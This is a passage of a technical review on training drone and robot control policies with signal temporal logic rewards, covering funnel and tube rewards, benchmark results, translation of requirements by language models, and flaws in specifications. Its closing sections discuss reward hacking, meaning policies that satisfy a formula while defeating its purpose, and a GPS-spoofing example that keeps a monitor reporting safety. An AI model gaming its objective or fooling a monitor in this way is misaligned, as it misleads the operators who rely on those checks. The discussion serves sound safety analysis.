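Suppose a drone 64 metres above a pad has to be less than 2 metres above it at some moment between seconds 40 and 50, and it may fly up to 70 metres high. The robustness is $2 - h$ for a height $h$, and its highest value is 2, so the reward simplifies to $\gamma(t) - h$. The funnel is a falling ceiling. With $t^* = 45$ and $\gamma_\infty = 1$, the ceiling is $69\,e^{-0.0941t} + 1$. The drone in the table descends at a steady 1.4 metres per second:

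| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (m) | 70.0 | 27.9 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Height (m) | 64 | 50 | 36 | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| Reward | 6.0 | −22.1 | −24.5 | −16.9 | −5.4 | 1.0 |

The flight meets the requirement but spends most of its time above the ceiling, which at first falls at 6.5 metres per second.

The negative rewards matter less than they seem to, because $\gamma(t)$ and $\rho_{\max}$ depend only on time and so add the same amount to every policy's return in flights of equal length. The funnel therefore cannot change which policy is best, and the learner in effect maximises the sum of the robustness at each step. For the landing, the best policy descends as fast as it can and stays down, whether the designer sets $t^*$ to 40 or 50.

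Saxena and colleagues nevertheless report that a simulated wheeled robot failed to learn its task without $\gamma(t)$ in the reward. The funnel may have made the best policy easier to find, or the training runs may have differed in length or by chance. Capping the reward at zero would make the bound affect which policy is best. A drone anywhere under the ceiling would receive 0, and a policy that kept it there throughout would have the highest possible return. Saxena and colleagues' algorithm for overlapping time intervals includes this cap, but the accompanying equation does not.

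The method needs only the current time, not a history of past states. It handles "always", "eventually" and "eventually always" when they apply to conditions without temporal operators, and it can combine the resulting formulas with "and". On one task for the wheeled robot, it achieved a robustness of 0.938 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.102 for Venkataraman and colleagues' method, in almost the same training time. The other tests used pendulums, a robot arm and a ball-in-cup task, but no aircraft. Saxena and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

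### Tubes: bounds on the position itself

A spatiotemporal tube is a region that moves and changes size over time, built so that any path that stays inside it satisfies the formula. *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) computes the tube before the flight. The lower and upper limits for each coordinate are curves, such as polynomials in time. A program adjusts their coefficients until the limits are far enough apart and the formula has positive robustness at a large number of sampled points in the tube. If the robustness is high enough at the samples and cannot change too fast between them, it is positive throughout the tube.

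For the landing, a tube could have its centre at $c(t) = 64 - 1.4t$ metres and a radius of $r(t) = 5 - 0.1t$ until second 45, then stay between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* rewards the policy at each step for its distance inside the edge:

$$r_t = k\,\big(r(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t)\rVert\big)$$

With $k = 1$, the same descent now earns a positive reward throughout:

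| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube (m) | 59–69 | 46–54 | 33–39 | 20–24 | 7–9 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Height (m) | 64 | 50 | 36 | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| Reward | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A drone that sinks at 2 metres per second is 12 metres below the tube's centre at second 20 and gets a reward of −9. Unlike the funnel reward, the tube reward penalises the drone for deviating from its planned time.

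The radius, like the funnel, depends only on time, so it cannot change which policy is best when all flights have equal length. In effect, the reward favours staying close to the centre line, with no extra penalty for crossing the tube's edge. As with other summed rewards, a flight that briefly leaves the tube can earn more than one that stays inside but further from the centre.

The paper proves that a path inside the tube satisfies the formula, but not that the trained policy stays inside. In its cart-pole test, the cart left the tube slightly between seconds 10 and 12, when the formula required it to be in its first target region. The team reports that the run still satisfied the formula, which is possible because a tube can be narrower than the region it passes through. The tests on a wheeled robot and a spacecraft also show individual runs without success rates. The team leaves firm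 safety guarantees to future work.

Das and colleagues prove that their own controller keeps the system inside the tube, but it needs a separate command for every state variable, and its commands grow without bound near the tube's edge. In the spacecraft test, this controller exceeded the permitted torque of 700 newton metres. The learned policy could not exceed that torque because its output range was limited. The same team used tubes to control a quadrotor in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025), again without reinforcement learning.

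The claim to cover the full class of STL also needs a qualification. A tube can represent any formula for which one exists, including formulas with "or", where the program commits to one option. But a tube fixes in advance where the drone will be at each moment, so it cannot respond to events. For the battery rule, it would have to bring the drone home once a minute whenever the battery might be low, even if it was not.

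### When the drone cannot keep up

The upper edge of the landing tube falls at 1.5 metres per second. If the drone can sink at no more than 1.3 metres per second, it leaves the tube after 25 seconds and is 4 metres above it at second 45. It still meets the deadline, dropping below 2 metres at second 47.7. The tube was therefore stricter than the requirement, and a different one could have suited this drone. With a limit of 1 metre per second, the drone would need 62 seconds, and no tube would let it meet the deadline. Training would not reveal that the deadline is impossible to meet, and would produce the policy that strays least from the tube.

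An engineer can check for such problems before training. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, give the shortest feasible deadline for a tube that shrinks at a constant rate:

$$T_{\min} = \frac{r_0}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the initial violation and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the worst-case rate at which the vehicle can reduce it. The drone starts 62 metres above its limit, so at 1.3 metres per second the formula gives 47.7 seconds. This calculation assumes the controller can set the sink rate directly, but a real drone also needs time to start and stop its descent.

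Wind raises the speed the drone needs. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) requires the permitted velocity to cover the fastest movement of the tube's edges plus the largest disturbance. To follow the landing tube in an updraught of 0.5 metres per second, the drone must be able to sink at 2 metres per second in still air.

Das and colleagues include an optional limit on the tube's slope. As printed, the limit restricts only rising edges, so it would not slow a descent. An engineer who computes a landing tube this way should limit the absolute value of the slope.

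### Rewarding tolerance to delay

Ordinary robustness measures how far a drone is from violating a requirement in metres, not seconds. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* trains policies for temporal robustness, the largest shift in time that doesn't change whether the requirement is met. If a drone has to reach the pad within 50 seconds and touches it from second 20 to 22, it could arrive almost 30 seconds later and still comply.

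The designer sets a delay $\delta$ that the policy should tolerate. For a formula "eventually $\varphi$", one version of the reward is $e^{\beta}$ at each step where $\varphi$ holds now and would also hold with every delay up to $\delta$, and 1 at all other steps. A second version replaces this yes-or-no test with the lowest robustness over those delays. Both adapt Aksaray and colleagues' exponential rewards and extend the stored history by $\delta$. At 50 steps a second, tolerating a five-second delay adds 250 states to the policy's input.

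For a simple condition such as "on the pad", the test is whether the drone has been there for all of the last $\delta$ seconds. With $\delta = 5$, the two-second visit above would earn no extra reward, despite its large tolerance to delay. The reward encourages the drone to arrive early and stay, which is sufficient for tolerance to delay but not always necessary.

The tests used a simulated warehouse robot on small grids. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal region and stay there for two steps. With the first version of the reward, it succeeded in 96.7 per cent of runs and would have tolerated a two-step delay in 96.3 per cent. In a patrol between two cells, it succeeded in 64.8 per cent of runs and would have tolerated a one-step delay in 55.0 per cent. The second version gave similar results. The researchers calculated these tolerances from undelayed runs and did not train a policy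 without temporal robustness for comparison, so the tests do not show how much tolerance the new reward added.

### Learning the timing from robustness

*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) sets no arrival times. Its method, STL-guided Stein variational policy gradient, maximises a smooth version of the whole flight's robustness. The simulator calculates how a small change in each command would change that score, so even a failed flight shows which commands to adjust. For "eventually", the soft maximum gives most weight to the moments when the drone is nearest its target, and training improves those first.

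The method trains 64 policies at once. Each policy's update also follows directions that improved similar policies, while a repelling term keeps the policies from all behaving alike. "Stein variational" in the method's name refers to this technique.

Four of the tasks used a simulated Crazyflie drone, controlled through commands for total thrust and rotation rates. In "Unlock", the drone had to stay in one region for 0.6 seconds to unlock a second, enter the second region within the next 2 seconds, and then return home before the 10-second mission ended. It was not allowed into the second region before unlocking it. In "Random Cue", a signal indicated one of two regions, which the drone first had to avoid and then occupy for half a second by the 5-second mark. The other two tasks were to hit a ball into a target and to knock out two of five pillars without toppling the plate on top. The table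 gives average success rates over six training runs, in per cent. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the system and uses it to plan.

| Task | Zheng and colleagues | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 87.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Random Cue | 71.9 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 74.3 |
| Ball | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pillars | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The other three methods used graded rewards that the team developed with an AI coding agent. When the team used such a reward with its own training method, the success rate on Unlock fell to 45.2 per cent, so the STL score accounts for part of the advantage. With one policy instead of 64, the rate on Unlock was zero. But the group of 64 also had 64 times as much simulated experience, and the team could choose the best policy from it. Training 64 policies without any exchange between them would show whether the exchange helps.

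Zheng and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie after retraining the policies for its motors and protective cage. It completed Random Cue on 37 of 60 flights. In the ball task, it succeeded once in 60 attempts and hit the target but then crashed in another.

### A drone that falls behind schedule

The methods differ in who sets the arrival time, and therefore in what happens when a drone is late.

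| Method | Who sets the arrival time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Funnel reward | The designer | Before training |
| Tube reward | An optimisation program | Before training |
| TGPO | A search guided by the critic | Before each flight |
| Temporal robustness | The learner, with a delay allowance from the designer | During training |
| Zheng and colleagues | The learner | During training |

In the mission at the start, the drone may visit A at any time in the first 30 seconds. Suppose it is scheduled to arrive at second 20, but a headwind prevents it from getting there before second 24. By then the tube has moved on towards the pad, and the drone, rewarded for following it, may cut the corner and miss A. TGPO's distance term still rewards the drone for moving towards A. But because the drone missed the planned time, the rules as printed never advance to the next subgoal, and the policy gets more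 reward by staying near A than by flying to the pad. The critic could score new schedules in mid-flight, but Meng and colleagues choose one only at the start.

The funnel reward for A lasts until the window ends at second 30, so a late drone can still reach A and then continue. An early drone has no reason to leave before second 30, so it then has 20 seconds to reach the pad. Zheng and colleagues' score depends only on the written time limits, so arriving at second 24 carries no penalty. The policy can use that freedom only if its inputs include whether it has already visited A.

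## What the written requirements capture and what they leave out

The methods so far take the formula as given and measure how well a policy meets it. But a policy can meet its formula and still fly in a way nobody wanted if the formula contains a mistake, omits something or relies on a wrong measurement. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than coding errors.

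### What STL captures well

STL can state limits, sequences and deadlines exactly. "Stay above 10 metres", "visit A before B" and "land within 50 seconds" each become a short formula, and an engineer can join them with "and" without changing what any of them requires. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) says formal specifications describe such behaviour more concisely than reward functions or demonstrations do. It also presents formal specifications as a possible answer to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

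Anyone who has the formula and the flight record can check whether the flight met the requirement. For example, the limits in the F-16 formula alone show that one of the reported robustness averages is impossible. A total reward is much harder to check because it depends on weights that papers often leave out.

Schirmer notes that a formal proof can cover the automatic translation of a specification into a monitor, so the monitor is correct by construction. Mistakes are then most likely in the specification itself and in the data the monitor receives.

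### Reading a formula

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification allows. They showed 62 adults the starting position of a grid-based capture-the-flag game and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every path that met the specification would win the game, at least one would lose, or no path could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases, with some specifications written as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

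The average accuracy was 45 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored 50 per cent on average. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. For an aircraft, this is the more dangerous error, because it means approving a formula that permits a crash.

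Participants preferred the English text but did not do significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the main difficulty. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field well were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none had tested that claim on people.

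Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tried to improve the results with practice. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, with only two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. One group only gave answers. The other two first had to draw either three winning paths to support the answer "valid" or one losing path to support "invalid". One of these two groups also had a monitor that rejected any path that did not satisfy the specification.

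Accuracy was 62 per cent without drawing, 66 per cent with drawing and 67 per cent with drawing and feedback, and the differences were not significant. Drawing may have helped so little because three winning paths cannot prove that no losing path exists. When people drew without the monitor, about a third of their paths violated the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

Both studies used artificial games and included many beginners. The specifications in the second study had 43 to 97 symbols. SpecGuard's formulas are far simpler, each with one comparison inside one operator. Even so, its published list repeats one requirement and sets a minimum altitude that a drone waiting to take off cannot meet.

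### From English to STL

Writing formulas may be harder than reading them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied how researchers and students understand linear temporal logic. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants made many mistakes translating English into formulas but tended to do well translating formulas into English. An engineer could therefore check a finished formula by asking a colleague to translate it back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence.

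Language models can now translate English requirements into formulas, though with many errors. In *RESTL* (AAAI 2026), Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of requirements and formulas. They then improved it with PPO, using rewards for the right variables, similar meaning, suitable length and overall similarity to a reference formula. Its accuracy was 68.4 per cent on one dataset and 59.9 per cent on another, up from 49.6 and 28.5 per cent before PPO. This measure compares formulas token by token, so it may not equal the share of formulas that are entirely correct.

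In 100 of the model's formulas, the team counted 15 errors in operators, 18 in numbers, 14 redundant parts and 6 errors in the basic conditions. Their examples, from a model without the PPO stage, show how much a small error can matter:

- **A wrong operator.** A signal had to remain below 0.3 for a period, but the model wrote "eventually" instead of "always". A single moment below 0.3 would satisfy that formula.
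- **A missing condition.** A car had to brake if its rear radar detected an obstacle while it was in reverse. The model left out the reverse gear, so the car would also have to brake when driving forwards.
- **An extra condition.** A temperature had to rise above 30 degrees at some point between the second and fourth hours. The model added that it must stay above 30 for that whole period. Fang and colleagues class this as redundancy, but it makes the requirement much stricter.

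*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on requirements that need a calculation. For example, "above 10,000 feet and at least 200 knots within half an hour" must be converted to 3,048 metres, 102.89 metres per second and 1,800 seconds. Their model uses a calculator for these conversions and then assembles the formula. On about 200 requirements written by people, it got 54 per cent completely right, compared with 53 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V4. The general-purpose models often invented operators, made conversion errors or confused one signal with another.

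Newer models may well translate requirements better, but some sentences have more than one reasonable translation. "When the drone rises above 10 metres" can mean the moment of crossing or all the time spent above that height, and only the person who wrote it knows which. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) aims for a translator that works on board a robot without asking for clarification, but warns that a valid formula may differ from the intended one. An engineer translating a geofence or minimum-altitude requirement has time to ask the writer what was meant.

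Software can find some mistakes more easily. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) develops an automatic check of whether any behaviour could satisfy a set of requirements. If an engineer added a requirement that the flight starts on the ground, such a check would reject it in combination with SpecGuard's minimum altitude, because no flight could satisfy both. It would miss an "eventually" written in place of "always", because that formula can be satisfied.

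### Smooth commands and energy

Requirements on position and speed do not limit how hard the motors work. Learned policies often react strongly to tiny changes in their input, so their commands fluctuate many times a second. The aircraft may hardly move in response, but the motors draw more current and get hotter. The spikes in the Crazyflie policies' turn rates are a milder, visible form of rough control.

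In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) compared a PID controller with two kinds of learned controller on a real quadcopter that follows a pilot's commanded turn rates. Neuroflight, an earlier system, had a complicated hand-written reward intended to produce smooth control. Their own controllers had a simpler reward, and the training algorithm directly penalised the policy for large differences between successive commands and for giving different commands in response to nearly identical inputs.

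| Controller | Average tracking error (degrees/s) | Average current (A) | Roughness of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Policies with smoothness penalty | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The roughness score separates the commands into frequencies and gives more weight to the faster ones. Neuroflight tracks almost as well as the PID controller but draws nearly three times the current. A 1.3 ampere-hour battery would last about three and a half minutes at Neuroflight's average current and 16 minutes at the penalised policies' average current. Neuroflight would meet a specification that only required a tracking error below 8 degrees per second, but the smoother policies would not. If the specification also limited current to 10 amperes, only the PID controller would meet it.

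The results also show that a smoothness reward can fail to keep commands smooth on hardware. Neuroflight's reward was meant to prevent rough commands in simulation, but they returned on the real drone. All ten policies trained with the direct penalty could fly.

Recent work treats limiting abrupt and large commands as a normal part of designing a flight controller. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) warns of overheating and mechanical failure, and penalises abrupt changes, sensitivity to the input and large commands. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) increases the penalty for changing commands for policies that will fly a real aircraft. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026), a filter and a rate limit smooth the policy's corrections before they reach the aircraft,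 and the reward also penalises effort.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, train the policy to predict its next command and penalise it for departing from the prediction. In a first test on the simulated one-legged Hopper, the roughness score fell from 0.857 to 0.712 and the average return rose slightly. Smoother control therefore does not always reduce performance, although it did increase the tracking error on Mysore and colleagues' drone.

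Learned controllers can also save energy. In *Learning to Exploit Passive Dynamics for Energy-Efficient Target Hopping* (2026), a quadcopter with a springy leg used 11.3 watts under a learned policy and 16.3 watts under a tuned PID controller, based on one run with each controller.

STL could express many of these qualities if engineers included them. If $\Delta u$ is the change in a motor command from one step to the next, $G\,(|\Delta u| < 0.1)$ rules out large jumps. It still allows a command to rise by 0.09 at one step and fall by 0.09 at the next, so an engineer would also need to limit the sum of $|\Delta u|$ over time. To limit energy use, the software can add up the energy used so far, and the formula can require that sum to stay below a set limit.

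Such limits have to apply to the commands or the current, because violations may barely show in the aircraft's motion. *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026) tests adaptive controllers. In one scenario, 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in the commands was faster than about 8 cycles per second, the frequency above which the motors increasingly fail to follow.

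### True and measured position

The person who writes "stay inside the fence" means the aircraft's true position, but the monitor receives only an estimate from the sensors and navigation software, so a GPS error can hide a real crossing.

Suppose a drone must stay within 100 metres of its base, and its controller holds it at 90 metres. A false GPS signal then shifts the measured position towards the base by half a metre per second. The controller reacts as if the drone were drifting inwards and flies it outwards.

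| Time (s) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured distance (m) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| True distance (m) | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| Margin calculated by the monitor (m) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| True margin (m) | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

After 30 seconds the monitor still gives a robustness of +10, although the true value is −5. The controller has flown the drone over the fence.

If the engineer knows that the position error never exceeds 3 metres, a measured margin of more than 3 metres guarantees that the drone is inside. A steady drift has no such limit. A second sensor can help here, and STL can express the comparison. An optical flow sensor would measure the true outward speed of 0.5 metres per second while the GPS speed stayed at zero. The requirement

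$$G\,(|v_{\text{GPS}} - v_{\text{flow}}| < 0.3)$$

would therefore fail as soon as the drift began. An attacker who shifted the position by only 0.2 metres per second would stay below this limit and still move the drone over the fence after 50 seconds. A tighter limit would catch that attack but would raise more false alarms from ordinary sensor noise.

In simulation, the reward and the test can use the true position, but on a real aircraft the test needs an independent measurement of position. Otherwise, a flight log with a false position can pass, and recomputing the verdict from the same log won't reveal the error.

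### Units, weights and priorities

Because STL's minimum compares margins as plain numbers, a change of units can reverse the ranking of two flights that both comply:

| | Altitude margin | Speed margin | Robustness with speed in m/s | Robustness with speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 3 m | 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) | 2 | 3 |
| Flight B | 2.5 m | 4 m/s (14.4 km/h) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With speed in metres per second, a learner would prefer flight B. With speed in kilometres per hour, it would prefer flight A.

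Normalisation (dividing each margin by a reference value) removes the units, but the designer still has to choose the reference. One sensible choice is the change that a typical gust causes. If such a gust shifts the altitude by 2 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second, flight A can absorb 1.5 gusts and flight B only 1.25. If it shifts the speed by 4 metres per second instead, flight A can absorb half a gust and flight B a whole one. The choice of reference values can change which flight counts as safer but not whether a flight passes, because the values are positive.

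When a reward adds its terms together, both the weights and the number of terms set priorities. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) rewards a robot for moving its legs and arm smoothly, and averages the scores within each group of joints. With a plain sum, the group with more joints would count for more, even though nobody had chosen that priority. SpecGuard's two identical obstacle requirements have a similar effect.

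Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, tested how such choices affect flying style. They trained three policies to bring a simulated Crazyflie to a target and hold it there: a baseline, a faster "acrobatic" one and a slower one for inspections. For the inspection policy, they increased the reward for low speed and ended training flights that exceeded a quarter of the baseline's speed limit or about a fifth of its rotation limit. They also cut the weight of the penalty for changing commands from 0.1 to 0.02. With tight rotation limits, a large penalty would discourage corrections and leave the quadrotor off target.

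The team reports that in 100 trials of the policies, the settling time changed as intended, while the final error stayed at about 2 per cent. All three policies could satisfy a formula that only required the drone to reach the target eventually and stay close to it, but an operator inspecting a bridge would not consider them equivalent.

A strict priority order removes the need to decide how many metres per second a metre is worth. It ranks two flights by the most important requirement and uses the next one only to break a tie. If each requirement is either met or not, weights can reproduce this order. With 4 points for the geofence, 2 for the altitude limit and 1 for the speed limit, meeting both lesser requirements cannot make up for leaving the fence, because 2 + 1 is less than 4.

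This strict order holds for single flights but not for averages. Suppose one policy leaves the fence on 10 per cent more flights than another but meets the speed limit on 50 per cent more. On average, it loses 0.4 points for the fence and gains 0.5 for the speed limit, so training favours it. Applying the strict order to failure rates prevents this trade, but it can produce a drone that never takes off, since that is the surest way to stay inside the fence. A more practical rule is for the designer to set an explicit acceptable failure rate for the fence, such as one flight in a thousand, and choose the best policy among those that meet it.

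### Meeting the formula and missing the purpose

Few of the studies described so far report a policy that scored well on a temporal-logic reward while defeating its purpose. The nearest case is Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' cart, which stayed in its first target region, but the reward favoured moving to the second. Baird and Coogan's shield allowed the longest permitted stay outside the range, but they had chosen a controller that pushed outwards. SpecGuard's drone that landed 7 metres from its target violated the waypoint requirement, so the formula detected that failure.

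The small number of these cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because most of the studies measure success by the formula and so count a policy that satisfies it in an unwanted way as successful. To detect such a policy, someone has to watch the flights or measure a quantity that the formula omits, as Mysore and colleagues did with the current.

Hand-written rewards may not produce the behaviour they are meant to encourage. Sakano (2025), in *A Framework for Black-Box Controller Design to Automatically Satisfy Specifications*, trained drivers for a Mario racing game with rewards for progress, speed, quick completion and staying on the track. One driver still left the road, despite a penalty for doing so. Sakano then used STL to examine a better driver. The requirement was that speed "should be kept low" in turns, and a program found the lowest limit that the recorded drive satisfied,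 about 44 metres per second. This limit only describes what the driver did, so a person still has to decide whether it is low.

Defenders of formal requirements can reply that an explicit list makes omissions easier to find and repair. For example, the interval in the F-16 formula makes it easy to see that the first 50 seconds are unconstrained. Adding $G_{[0,50]}\,(V > 300)$ would require the aircraft to stay above 300 feet per second during that time. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues likewise corrected their cart's behavior by adding one formula.

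The reply is weaker when the requirement omits a whole quality. People can't tell from a tracking requirement that it needs a limit on current, and Siu and colleagues' participants overlooked losing paths even with the complete specification in front of them. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate varied flights that only just satisfy the formula and show them to the people checking it. Such flights would mainly test the limits already in the formula. For the F-16, they would include airspeeds close to 475 feet per second in the last ten seconds, but not necessarily a stall at second 20.

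The search could look for missing limits by keeping the formula satisfied while pushing some other quantity to its worst value, such as by minimizing airspeed or maximizing motor current. An engineer would still have to choose which quantities to try, but would not need to know in advance which ones the formula fails to limit.
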